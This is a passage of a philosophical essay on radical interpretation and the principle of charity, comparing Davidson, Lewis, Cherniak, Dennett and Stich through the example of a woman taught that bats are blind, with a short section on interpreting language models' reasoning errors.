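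The interpreter moves back and forth, using what she thinks speakers believe to improve her account of what they mean, and the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she can withdraw any attribution but cannot give up charity, because every interpretation depends on it. Davidson sometimes described the aim as maximising agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this misleading, because a good interpreter also uses what she knows of a person's history and psychology, and will attribute a false belief when that makes more sense. Ludwig notes that the principle of correspondence moves towards Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, one of several rival standards that philosophers, including David Lewis, have proposed.

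### "Our own view of what is right"

In *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson said that the interpreter makes speakers right "according, of course, to our own view of what is right". In one respect this is harmless, though it can sound like an admission that she is projecting her opinions onto them. To write "it is raining" in her notes, she has to rely on her own judgement of the weather, as a meteorologist would, but the note is about the rain, not her opinion of it. If the water turns out to have come from a garden sprinkler, she or anyone else who was there can correct the note.

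The interpreter's logic is harder to correct. Eelink explains that Davidson thought it inconceivable that an interpreter could find a speaker who used a fundamentally different logic, for much the same reason that Quine gave about supposedly prelogical peoples. She can discover that Kurt has contradicted himself about the weather, but not that his beliefs are inconsistent throughout, because she would take apparent inconsistency on that scale as a sign that she had misinterpreted him.

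Charity also gives her less licence to project her own beliefs than it may seem to. Correspondence applies mainly to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept or reject because of what is in front of them, and "Bats are blind" is not one of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the less directly a belief is connected with its causes, the more ways there are to explain how a speaker could reasonably believe something false. To work out what someone thinks about bats, a careful follower of Davidson would want to know what that person had read and heard about them. Two interpreters who disagreed about bats themselves could still agree about what the speaker believed.

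### Why Davidson thought charity was unavoidable

"Charity is forced on us," Davidson wrote, "whether we like it or not", if we want to understand others. He did not think of it as a working assumption that might turn out to be wrong about some speakers.

His main reason was that beliefs depend on one another for their content. In an example that Eelink discusses, John says that Mary believes a cloud is passing before the sun. For this to be a belief about a cloud, Mary must have many other beliefs about what clouds are like and where they are found. If she thought clouds were made of wood and lived in burrows, John would have no reason to say her belief was about clouds. So even when he thinks Mary is wrong about this cloud, he has to credit her with many other beliefs that he considers true. Davidson gave a similar argument for coherence. A belief is the belief that it is raining partly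 because of its logical relations to other beliefs, such as its conflict with the belief that it is dry.

Critics reply that this shows much less than Davidson wanted. John and Mary may need to agree about what a cloud is, but they could still disagree about almost every matter of fact, including whether there are any clouds today. Eelink suggests that Davidson could answer by following Quine, who denied a sharp line between truths about meaning and truths about the world. What Mary means by "cloud" depends on what she applies the word to. If she never applied it to anything John would call a cloud, he would have no reason to translate her word as "cloud". Eelink admits that the argument is somewhat circular, since someone who doubts charity could also doubt that we are entitled to attribute beliefs to others.

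Even if the argument works, it concerns only what interpreters have to do. Ludwig identifies a further assumption, that because interpretation requires speakers to be largely right about their surroundings, being largely right is part of being a speaker. This follows only if an interpreter could, in principle, understand every speaker. Davidson thought so for a reason he took from Quine, that language is for communicating, so others must be able to discover whatever people mean from what they say and do.

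Representationalists can accept that charity is the best available method and still think that a creature could have beliefs no interpreter would ever discover. Ludwig objects that if several incompatible interpretations fit all the evidence, the natural conclusion is that the interpreter's evidence leaves something out. Her need for charity would then not show that charity is part of what makes someone a speaker. Davidson instead concluded that all the successful interpretations capture the facts equally well.

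### Blue emeralds and the area south of Rome

One of Davidson's examples of competing interpretations involves a woman who often uses the word "blue" for things that most people call green, such as emeralds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when she says "That emerald is blue", an interpreter can understand her in two ways:

| | "Blue" means green | "Blue" means blue |
|---|---|---|
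| What she believes about the emerald | It is green | It is blue |
| Is what she says true? | Yes | No |

Davidson held that the interpreter can attribute either the false belief or the unusual meaning, provided she sticks to her choice, and that no fact makes one of them correct. A rule that only maximised true beliefs would always favour the unusual meaning, so nobody could ever be wrong about a colour. Davidson's version of charity allows the interpreter to attribute the false belief if doing so makes the speaker easier to understand.

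The example isn't entirely convincing, because the interpreter can ask more questions. If the woman also calls grass and limes blue, and has another word for the sky, she probably uses "blue" to mean green. If she gets the colour of everything but emeralds right, she may have a strange belief about emeralds. Davidson's claim concerns cases where an interpreter could explain every further answer as a difference in either belief or meaning, by adjusting the other beliefs and meanings they attribute to the speaker. A turquoise scarf may be a better example. If one person calls it blue and another calls it green, there may be nothing to settle whether they disagree about the scarf or use the words slightly differently.

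His other example concerns what words refer to. Normally, we would interpret "Rome is a city in Italy" with these rules:

- "Rome" refers to Rome.
- "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy.

An eccentric interpreter could use these instead:

- "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome.
- "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy.

On the eccentric interpretation, the sentence is about a stretch of land 100 miles south of Rome, and it is true if and only if an Italian city lies 100 miles north of that land. Since Rome is what lies there, the condition holds exactly when Rome is a city in Italy, and the two interpretations always agree about whether the sentence is true. Quine's example of Fido and everything except Fido works the same way. Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was as harmless as having more than one temperature scale.

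But Davidson also thought that the causes of people's simplest beliefs determine what those beliefs are about, which seems to count against the eccentric interpretation. Someone who stands in front of the Colosseum and says "This is Rome" is responding to the city, not to a place 100 miles away. Eelink observes that the inscrutability of reference follows easily if the T-sentences only have to be true, but that Davidson needs a separate argument for it once he adds a requirement about causes.

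### Could most of our beliefs be false?

Davidson used his account of interpretation to argue that "beliefs are by nature generally true". He meant that any particular belief may be false, but a person's general picture of the world can't be badly wrong. He didn't mean that more than half of a person's beliefs would prove correct if counted, since beliefs have no definite number.

Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, discusses the philosopher Barry Stroud's distinction between the claim that no interpreter could correctly interpret a speaker and conclude that most of the speaker's beliefs were false, and the claim that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. Charity supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because two people who shared the same delusions might understand each other perfectly well.

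To rule out shared error, Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter. She knows everything about the world, including what would cause us to accept each of our sentences, but has to work out what we mean the same way any other interpreter would. Charity requires her to find that we largely agree with her. Since all her beliefs are true, most of ours must be true.

The argument assumes that the omniscient interpreter could interpret anyone who had beliefs. Eelink reports A. C. Genova's point that she might be unable to understand a massively mistaken person. Ernest Lepore and Ludwig objected that we could just as easily imagine an interpreter whose beliefs were nearly all false. She too would find that we largely agreed with her, which would seem to show that most of our beliefs were false. Eelink replies that this second interpreter couldn't interpret us correctly, because she would be wrong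 about the rain, the rabbits and everything else that prompts us to speak. The reply is good, but it means that successful interpreters must already be mostly right about the world, which someone worried about shared error would not grant. Davidson eventually regretted the omniscient interpreter example as one of his "sorties into science fiction".

McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, thought the conclusion was a reason to reject charity. He argued that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which he considered absurd. He preferred a method in which the interpreter first works out what a subject experiences and only then assigns beliefs and meanings. If a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows nothing about refraction, the interpreter can attribute the belief that it is bent.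 The interpreter could do the same for a subject whose experiences were always misleading.

Davidson would not have found the consequence absurd. He said that anyone who accepted his account could "tell the sceptic to get lost". McGinn's objection will therefore persuade only those who already think we could be wrong about nearly everything. McGinn's method also needs a subject that has perceptual experiences, and an interpreter who can identify them before she knows what the subject believes. Identifying the experiences may be no easier than identifying the beliefs.

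Davidson came to rely on a causal argument that doesn't need an omniscient interpreter. People learn some of their first words in the presence of the things those words are about. If someone has learned to accept a sentence when there is a fire nearby, the sentence is about fires, and it will usually be true when they accept it. Beliefs like these give content to the rest, so a person's beliefs can't all be false.

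Sosa objects that a disposition to say "Fire!" when there is a fire need not come from experience of fires. It could be innate, and someone born with it might understand the word without ever having encountered a fire. He also imagines a person whose brain came under the control of demonic technicians while she slept last night, a case Davidson's argument does not rule out. Her words would presumably still mean what they meant yesterday, but she could now be wrong about everything she seems to see. So even if the causal argument works, it doesn't show that a speaker is right about any particular thing at any particular time.

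### Triangulation

The causal argument also needs a way to decide which cause a belief is about. A speaker who says "Gavagai" is responding to light, to a rabbit and to a long series of earlier events. Davidson's answer was triangulation, a term from surveying, where sightings from two places are used to locate a distant point. The speaker and the interpreter both react to the rabbit, and each also reacts to the other's reaction. Different light reaches their eyes, but the causes of their responses meet at the rabbit, so Davidson says the word is about rabbits rather than patterns of light.

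The rabbit's birth is also a cause of both responses, so finding a common cause isn't enough. The two people must also find the same thing salient and have similar ideas of which things are alike. Triangulation depends on the similarity that the principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to assume.

Davidson also used triangulation to explain how a belief can be mistaken. If an animal living alone reacts the same way to hares and rabbits, it may be confusing the two, or it may be treating them as a single kind of thing, like the frog whose inner state might stand for "fly or bee". Davidson thought that nothing about the animal by itself could make one of these descriptions right. If it shared a language with another creature, its words would have standards of correct use that it could fail to meet. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that what it believes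 may differ from what is true. He also argued that only a creature that communicates in language can understand this, which would mean that dogs have no beliefs.

Triangulation requires far more of a subject than the evidence about "Es regnet" did. For that evidence, Kurt only had to respond to the rain in a regular way and hold sentences true. To triangulate, he must live in the same world as his interpreter, notice how she responds to it, and understand that he could be wrong.

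Philosophers still dispute the argument. A second person could help us find out what a creature is thinking about even if the creature could think without one. Two people can also agree and both be wrong, so being right must take more than agreement. Eelink nevertheless defends the idea as an essential part of Davidson's case. If Davidson is right that a belief's content depends partly on the believer's past dealings with the world and with other people, two physically identical individuals with different histories could have different beliefs, and someone who examined only their brains couldn't tell.

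## Whose standards: truth, similarity to us, or minimal rationality

Davidson's principle of charity is one of several rules an interpreter could follow. These rules lead to mostly the same interpretations of well-informed people who reason well, so a better test case is someone who learned something false from people she had good reason to trust.

Suppose Nell grew up on an island where her parents, her teachers and the only book about animals all told her that bats are blind. If you ask her, she says, "Bats are blind." Some bats live in her barn, and when she wants to watch them, she stands in full view but keeps very quiet to avoid frightening them. She also hangs a lamp over the hay to keep them off it, because she has noticed that they avoid light. It has never occurred to her that a blind animal couldn't do that.

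### Making the subject right

The simplest rule is to credit the subject with as many true beliefs as possible. Bats can see, so an interpreter who follows this rule will look for a meaning of "blind" that makes Nell's sentence true. Perhaps she means "able to find its way by sound", as the bats in her barn do. But she also calls her grandfather blind, because he lost his sight. The interpreter can then take "blind" to mean "unable to see, or able to find its way by sound", which is true of both. Nothing Nell says about blindness can refute an interpreter willing to keep adding to the definition.

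Her actions are harder to explain. If she thinks bats can see, it is unclear why she is so careful about noise but so careless about standing in the open. The interpreter could say she believes that the sight of a person doesn't frighten bats, but that may well be false too, and nobody ever told her so.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) called a rule like this a crude version of charity. Davidson's version allowed for mistakes, and other philosophers tried to say more exactly which mistakes are understandable.

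### Errors we would have made

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute to a person a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. The person's beliefs can be quite different from the interpreter's.

In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted Paul's statement to be true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter would say that Paul is talking about the man he can see and has made a mistake that anyone might make.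 She would also take Nell to believe that bats are blind, because most people would believe it if everyone they trusted said so.

Lewis made this idea more precise. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a person, including how they move, what light and sound have reached them, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. He asked how those facts determine what the person believes, wants and means. He wasn't offering a practical method, since no real interpreter could know so much.

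His improved principle of charity uses the idea of an inductive method, which is a way of getting from evidence to beliefs. For an interpretation of Nell to be acceptable, there must be some method *M* such that, approximately:

*M*(our evidence) = our beliefs

*M*(Nell's evidence) = the beliefs we attribute to Nell

There must also be a common set of basic values that would produce approximately our desires given our beliefs, and approximately her desires given her beliefs. Lewis said "approximately" because upbringing can also affect how people reason and what they value, as when someone learns to be wary of hasty generalisations or to like raw eel.

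A separate rule, the Rationalization Principle, requires that Nell's beliefs and desires give her good reasons for what she does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values to her of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The action she takes should have the highest expected utility of those open to her. For example, standing quietly in full view of bats makes sense for someone who thinks they can hear but not see, and who doesn't want to frighten them.

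Lewis's four remaining constraints concern language. Speakers should generally try to say what is true and expect others to do the same. A finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings of their sentences. What they are disposed to say should normally reveal their beliefs, and those beliefs should be the same whether we state them in their language or in ours. Lewis thought Davidson had relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain, and then assign meanings. On this approach, where Nell stands in the barn is evidence of her beliefs, just as her remark about bats is.

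Lewis wanted to attribute to the subject the errors that "we would have made, or should have made" with the subject's evidence and training. The errors we would make can differ from the ones we should make. The lamp over the hay gave Nell evidence that bats can see, which a naturalist with her upbringing might have noticed but many people would not. An interpreter who reasons unusually well will get Nell's beliefs wrong if she asks what she herself would have believed in Nell's place.

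Lewis anticipated the complaint that interpretation depends on our own opinion of what is reasonable. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he replied. Interpreters do have to use their own judgement, but two careful interpreters could still judge differently. Lewis accepted that this might leave some questions without a definite answer, such as what exactly a compulsive thief with confused desires wants. But he did not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about someone's beliefs. If someone proved otherwise, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

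Lewis later changed his mind about judging each person alone. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares a person with a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state means that a particular number is in the calculator's memory because of what that state does in calculators of that model. It still means this in a faulty calculator where the state no longer has its usual effects. Similarly, someone in the state that normally plays the role of a certain belief in human beings could have that belief even if it makes little difference to their own behaviour. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind an individual belongs to, and that this could leave its beliefs indeterminate.

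### Why no finite reasoner can be ideal

Nell's beliefs about bats are inconsistent. She thinks that they are blind and that they avoid lamplight, and she would agree that a blind animal couldn't see a lamp. An interpreter who required perfect consistency would have to deny that she believes all three.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that if having beliefs required ideal rationality, nobody would have any. In one version of the ideal, a person believes everything that follows from what they already believe. But "Bats are blind" entails that bats are blind or snow is green, that bats are blind or snow is green or grass is red, and so on without end. Most consequences of any belief are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

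A weaker ideal requires only the inferences that would be useful by the person's own standards, but this is still too much. Cherniak's example was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. When he was writing, mathematicians had long wanted to know whether it followed from axioms they accepted, and they had failed to find out. Nobody concluded from this that they didn't accept the axioms.

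Perfect consistency is just as demanding. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to try every combination of true and false for the simple claims in it until one makes all the beliefs true. With 100 simple claims there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second could need 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster methods work for many sets of beliefs, but nobody has found one that is fast for all of them. Cherniak pointed out that even a creature with the resources of a galaxy would have limits of this kind. A creature with limited time would also be foolish to spend it on trivial inferences when it could be escaping from a flood.

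At the other extreme, an interpreter could say that people believe whatever they would affirm, without requiring them to draw any inferences. Then Nell's belief that bats are blind would give us no reason to expect her to stand in the open, or to do anything except say that bats are blind. Cherniak concluded that we use a standard between these extremes. To have a set of beliefs and desires, a person must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given those beliefs and desires. They must also remove some of the inconsistencies that arise, and must not do too many things that make no sense given what they believe and want. Without this last condition, a creature that behaved at random would eventually do enough to count as having almost any beliefs.

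Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of any standard short of perfection, and Cherniak answered that the subject's psychology could. People find some inferences much easier than others, and they are far more likely to draw a conclusion when they have all the premises in mind together. If someone is thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger the landlord and that they are playing the trumpet, it would be very odd for them not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. It would be less odd if they held one of those beliefs but weren't thinking about it at the time. Nell thinks about lamps when she is storing hay and about blindness when she is watching bats, so an interpreter can attribute both beliefs to her and explain why she has missed the conflict.

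Philosophers disagree about how much logical ability every believer must have. Cherniak left open whether all believers must be able to make any particular inference, such as inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Evnine (2001) argued against him that certain logical abilities are universal. If Cherniak's standard is right, an interpreter needs to know which inferences are easy for the subject before deciding which failures count against attributing a belief. We have a fair idea of this for people, but we would have to find out for an unfamiliar kind of mind, and it is hard to see how to do that without first attributing some beliefs to it.

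### Consistent but absurd

Minimal rationality also does not settle much of what a person believes. The philosopher Robert Williams distinguishes attitudes that merely fit together from attitudes that are reasonable, and argues that an interpreter who requires only that attitudes fit together cannot rule out absurd interpretations.

Suppose Nell will never leave her island. An eccentric interpreter says she believes that nothing exists beyond the horizon and cares only about what happens on this side of it. These beliefs and desires are consistent, and they make as much sense of her fishing, farming and bat-watching as the usual interpretation does. When she says that there are trains on the mainland, the interpreter explains that she enjoys making those sounds. Lewis's preferred method at first treats speech as just more behaviour, so the Rationalization Principle alone doesn't exclude this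 interpretation.

It is absurd because Nell has no reason to believe this. She has met visitors and received letters from the mainland, and a reasonable person with that evidence would believe that the mainland exists. An interpreter who also requires beliefs to be reasonable can therefore reject the eccentric interpretation. The interpreter needs to require reasonable desires too, since almost any behaviour can be made to look sensible by inventing a strange enough desire.

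Williams's argument is a good reason to use more than consistency, but doing so makes the interpreter's own judgement matter more. Interpreters can often agree about whether two beliefs contradict each other while disagreeing about what the evidence supports. People also hold unreasonable beliefs, as committed conspiracy theorists do. So an interpreter can prefer to attribute reasonable attitudes when everything else is equal, but can't always insist on them.

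### What I would believe and what she should believe

Stich (1983) argued that when we say what someone believes, we are comparing them with ourselves. On this view, an interpreter's own idea of what is reasonable affects which beliefs they attribute to someone else.

Stich took up Quine's idea that reporting a belief is like playing a part. Someone who says "Nell believes that bats are blind" acts out an assertion of "Bats are blind" and claims that Nell is in a state similar to the one that would normally cause them to say that sincerely. Stich mentions three kinds of similarity: the two states might have similar causes and effects, they might be surrounded by similar beliefs, or the words that express them might refer to the same things.

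Similarity comes in degrees, and which kind matters depends on why we are asking. Stich describes Mrs T, who still says that President McKinley was assassinated as she loses the rest of her memory. The more she forgets, the less inclined we are to say that she believes it. But suppose she thinks her husband is receiving electric shocks, and someone tells her that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated and a green one will stop them if he wasn't. If she rushes to the red button, we find it hard not to say that she believes he was assassinated. Similarly, we naturally say that a dog barking up an oak believes there is a squirrel in it. We become less sure when someone asks whether the dog knows that squirrels are animals, or could tell one from a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel.

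If this is how belief reports work, they should become less useful as minds become less like ours. Stich discusses the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's report that the Nuer believe a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. Many people first think that anyone who believed this must be unable to recognise a contradiction. After learning more about Nuer rituals and beliefs, some come to see the belief as a sensible part of a different way of understanding the world. Stich thinks either explanation undermines the report. If the Nuer reason so differently from us, or have such different surrounding beliefs, it is doubtful that our sentence "The cucumber is an ox" captures what they think.

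Davidson argued that if we couldn't translate anything a group said, we would have no grounds for thinking they had beliefs. Stich replied by imagining a line of people, each with beliefs very similar to those of their neighbours. We stand at one end, and at the other is someone whose beliefs we can't express at all. That person could still have states that worked like beliefs, and might even cope with the world better than we do. An anthropologist could borrow the person's words and explain at length how they were connected with one another and with what the person did, but no short sentence in our language would express what the person believed.

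Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that interpreters should use a different standard. To predict a system's behaviour, an interpreter begins with the beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and needs. These will mostly be truths that matter to it and that it could have learned from experience. The interpreter can also attribute false beliefs, but must be able to explain where they came from, for example by pointing to Nell's upbringing.

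Dennett answered an earlier version of Stich's argument in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He denied that interpreters simply project whatever they happen to think. Suppose Nell's interpreter can't help feeling that a coin that has landed heads five times is due to land tails, though he knows this is a mistake. He will say that she expects tails if he asks what he would expect in her place, but that she thinks heads and tails are equally likely if he asks what she ought to expect. Dennett's standard is what she ought to expect, so interpreters can leave out their own bad habits as long as they recognise them.

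But they can't leave out habits that they take to be good reasoning. Dennett accepted that a list of our considered judgements about how people ought to think is also a list of how we do think, so his standard and Stich's will often give the same result. They differ most over creatures very unlike us. Such a creature could still have needs and evidence, and an interpreter might work out from these what it ought to believe. But this doesn't answer Stich's worry about the dog. We may agree that the dog ought to believe something about what is up the tree and still have no word that divides things up as the dog does.

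### Can charity explain away human errors?

Psychologists have tried to show by experiment that people reason badly, which may seem impossible if interpreters must find people largely rational. Peter Wason showed people four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people chose E alone or E and 4, and in Wason's early experiments fewer than one in ten got it right.

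Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about discrimination and social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

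A charitable interpreter might suspect that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fewer people made the mistake, but more than half still did. The charitable interpretation therefore explained some of the answers, but the rest still looked like errors.

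Some philosophers wanted a stronger principle of charity. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, so experiments could reveal slips or illusions but not a basic incompetence. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) rejected the philosophical arguments that experiments could never demonstrate irrationality. Stich had earlier pointed out, in discussing belief, that we can easily imagine an injury or illness changing the way we reason. It would be strange to conclude, without investigating, that this could never happen.

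A similar dispute arose over preferences. Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak thought Davidson was wrong, because people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences. His standard allows an interpreter to attribute such preferences. Someone who gets the Linda problem wrong will still make thousands of easy inferences the same day, and these are enough to support attributing beliefs to them.

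### Apparently irrational cultures and language models

Anthropologists had faced the same problem in interpreting other cultures. Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande of central Africa, who believed that witchcraft passed from father to son. He thought it followed that if one man was a witch, all the men of his clan were. The Azande saw the point of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch argued in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) that a European who kept pressing them towards a contradiction had misunderstood them, because they were not trying to build a theory of witchcraft. His critics replied that an outsider couldn't understand the Azande at all without some shared standards of truth and inference.

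Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, apply this debate to language models. They ask how such impressive systems can behave in ways that seem so irrational, and recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed for making sense of other cultures. Pluralist approaches don't require one standard to suit every case. Browning and Theunissen argue that pluralism also helps us see when we should call behaviour irrational and explain it without appealing to reasons.

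The choice of standard matters more for a language model than for Nell. Suppose a developer trains a model on text in which everyone agrees that bats are blind. Under the principle of humanity, we consider what a person would believe in the model's place, but no person has ever learned about the world just by predicting trillions of words. Lewis's rule requires a single method of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from the training text to the model's beliefs, and it is not obvious that one exists. His later idea of judging an individual by its kind doesn't settle the matter either, because the relevant kind could be this particular model, all language models or everything that uses language.

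Models' mistakes may also be unlike ours. In 2024, researchers gave language models problems like those psychologists use to study human reasoning. The Decoder reported that most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Sometimes a model explained the problem correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion, and models often gave completely different answers when asked the same question again. Those models are long out of date, but their errors show the limits of asking what we would have thought in their position. An interpreter using Cherniak's standard could still ask whether a model made enough useful inferences to count as having beliefs, without expecting it to find the same inferences easy that we do.

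Sometimes a mistake is better explained without mentioning beliefs. Older models often miscounted the letters in ordinary words. A single token often contains several letters, so a model doesn't receive the individual letters separately. An interpreter looking for reasons might instead have credited the models with odd beliefs about spelling. An investigator can test the token explanation by putting spaces between the letters and asking again. If the count is now correct, the way the text was divided probably caused the mistake.

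## Whether an attribution that depends on norms can be objective

Lewis, Cherniak and Dennett would use somewhat different standards to work out what Nell believes about bats. If the result depends on the standard, and the interpreter supplies the standard, it is tempting to conclude that belief attributions tell us more about interpreters than about Nell. As an argument, the thought runs as follows:

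1. To attribute beliefs to a system, an interpreter must fit its behaviour to norms of consistency and truth.
2. Those norms are the interpreter's.
3. Whatever depends on the interpreter's norms is not a fact about the system.
4. Therefore, attributions of belief do not state facts about the system.

Someone who accepted this conclusion could still talk about beliefs in everyday life, as Quine did, but could no longer say that one person was right and another wrong about what Nell, or a language model, really believes.

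### Inner causes

Representationalists can grant that interpreters need norms to discover what someone believes, but deny that having a belief depends on norms. On their view, an inner state makes it true that Nell believes bats are blind, and norms of consistency only help us guess that she is in that state.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes a strong version of this view, which he attributes to Jerry Fodor. On Fodor's account, beliefs are formulas in the brain, written in an inner language. Everyday talk of belief gives a blurred picture of a pattern that would look much sharper if we could examine the brain directly. The blur comes from slips and other interference between people's beliefs and their behaviour.

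An investigator who could look inside Nell's head would still have to decide which state was her belief that bats are blind. The investigator might look for a state that Nell's teachers produced and that leads Nell to keep quiet and stand in the open when she doesn't want to frighten the bats. But this identifies the state partly by the actions it would make sensible, so it uses norms. Representationalists have tried to avoid this. Lewis's comparison with calculators relies on what a state usually does in things of a certain kind, and Dretske's account of magnetic bacteria relies on what a state is for. If an account of that sort works for beliefs, the argument shows only that interpreters need norms, which doesn't threaten the objectivity of facts about belief.

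Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, agrees that beliefs have a physical basis: he holds that every mental event is also a physical event, and denies that mental events are "merely projected by the attributer". But he thinks no strict law connects kinds of belief with kinds of physical state, because we identify beliefs partly by their rational connections with one another, and nothing in physics corresponds to those connections.

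Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, asks why studying what a radical interpreter must do should tell us what belief is, and finds very little argument for this in Davidson's work. Davidson once thought that understanding anyone's speech involved radical interpretation. That would have been a reason, but he later gave up the view. Ellis doesn't conclude that Davidson was wrong. Still, a representationalist needs some reason to accept that norms are part of belief itself, and the sceptical argument doesn't provide one. Interpretivists already accept this, so they have to find the argument's mistake elsewhere.

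### Whose norms?

Davidson admits that an interpreter has "no other standards of rationality to fall back on than his own". He means that the interpreter has to rely on his own understanding of the norms, which doesn't make the norms his. A football referee likewise has only her own understanding of the offside rule to go by, but the rule isn't hers, since she can misapply it and other referees can correct her. On Davidson's account, some norms of consistency are part of what belief is, so an interpreter who ignored them would no longer be talking about belief, even by a more relaxed standard.

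The fact that physicists also rely on norms is not enough to answer the sceptic. Physicists must reason consistently about electrons, but they don't expect electrons to be consistent. An interpreter expects consistency of both himself and Nell, which is why Davidson calls the standard "interpersonal".

His reply is convincing for norms that anyone must apply to be attributing beliefs at all. Lewis, Cherniak and Dennett would all be suspicious of an interpretation on which Nell accepted and rejected the same short sentence at the same time. His reply is less convincing about whether she ought to have realised from the lamp that bats can see. A naturalist and a farmer might disagree about that without either misunderstanding what a belief is. Where an attribution depends on such a judgement, the sceptic can still say that it depends on who is interpreting.

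### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Even then, the attribution may state a fact. A mushroom is poisonous only in relation to the creatures that might eat it. But it is a fact about the death cap that it is poisonous to people, and this would be true even if nobody ever picked one.

Davidson's own comparison is with measurement. Two scales for temperature convert by a formula:

F = 1.8 × C + 32

The claim that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius doesn't conflict with the claim that it freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, uses this example to explain a mistake about interpretation. There is no fact about which scale is correct, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about the temperature.

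Davidson thinks that belief reports work like measurements. When we say that a box weighs 8 pounds, we use a number to keep track of how heavy the box is compared with other things, but the number isn't in the box. Similarly, when we say that Nell believes that bats are blind, we use one of our own sentences to keep track of her state of mind, and the sentence doesn't have to be inside her. Another interpreter might use different sentences equally well.

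Some claims we make using a scale are true only on that scale. Days of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps between them are equal on both scales. But 20 is twice 10, whereas 68 isn't twice 50, so calling the second day "twice as warm" as the first reflects the choice of scale rather than a fact about the weather. Davidson's rule is that "the invariant is the fact of the matter", which here is the equality of the steps.

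The rule works well for his eccentric interpretation of "Rome", which never changes whether a sentence is true. An interpreter only has to avoid mixing it with the usual interpretation, just as someone giving temperatures has to stick to one scale.

Colours are harder to fit to the comparison with temperature scales. In Davidson's emerald example, what the woman says is false on one interpretation and true on the other, whereas changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes an accurate thermometer faulty.

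Davidson could reply that whether a speaker is mistaken about a colour depends on the chosen interpretation, just as whether one thing is twice as warm as another depends on the temperature scale. Only the combination of what the speaker means and what she believes would be invariant. This reply is consistent, but it gives up a lot. People who ask what a language model believes about bats often want to know whether it is mistaken. If one acceptable interpretation gave the model a false belief and another gave it an unusual meaning for "blind", the model would still be in some definite state, but there would be no fact, independent of interpretation, about whether it is mistaken.

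Physics can also describe what both temperature scales measure, because heat is a matter of molecular motion. Pietroski, like Davidson, thinks that meaning has no such reduction, but he doesn't think this makes the variety of interpretations more worrying. Davidson calls the analogy imperfect for another reason. People can agree about the properties of numbers before using them to measure anything, but two interpreters can't agree on what their own sentences mean without already interpreting each other. *Measuring the Mental*, which defends the analogy, traces much of the indeterminacy of meaning to indeterminacy in rationality itself. If that is right, interpreters may disagree because they have different ideas of what is reasonable, and no formula converts one of these ideas into another.

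### Patterns in noise

Dennett thought that the comparison with temperature made rival interpretations look too much alike, so he preferred to compare them with descriptions of a noisy picture. He made six pictures, each ninety dots wide and ten high, from a design he called "bar code", a row of five black squares with white squares between them. In each picture, a program switched some of the dots at random, 25% of them in two cases. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) recreates the set and gives the share of switched dots as 1% in the clearest picture and 50% in the worst. The bars are still visible at 25%, but at 50% each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so nothing of the design remains.

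Dennett explained when a pattern is real by asking how much information it takes to send a picture to someone else. Sending a picture of 900 dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. Sending the message "bar code, with the following exceptions" and then listing them may take fewer bits. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

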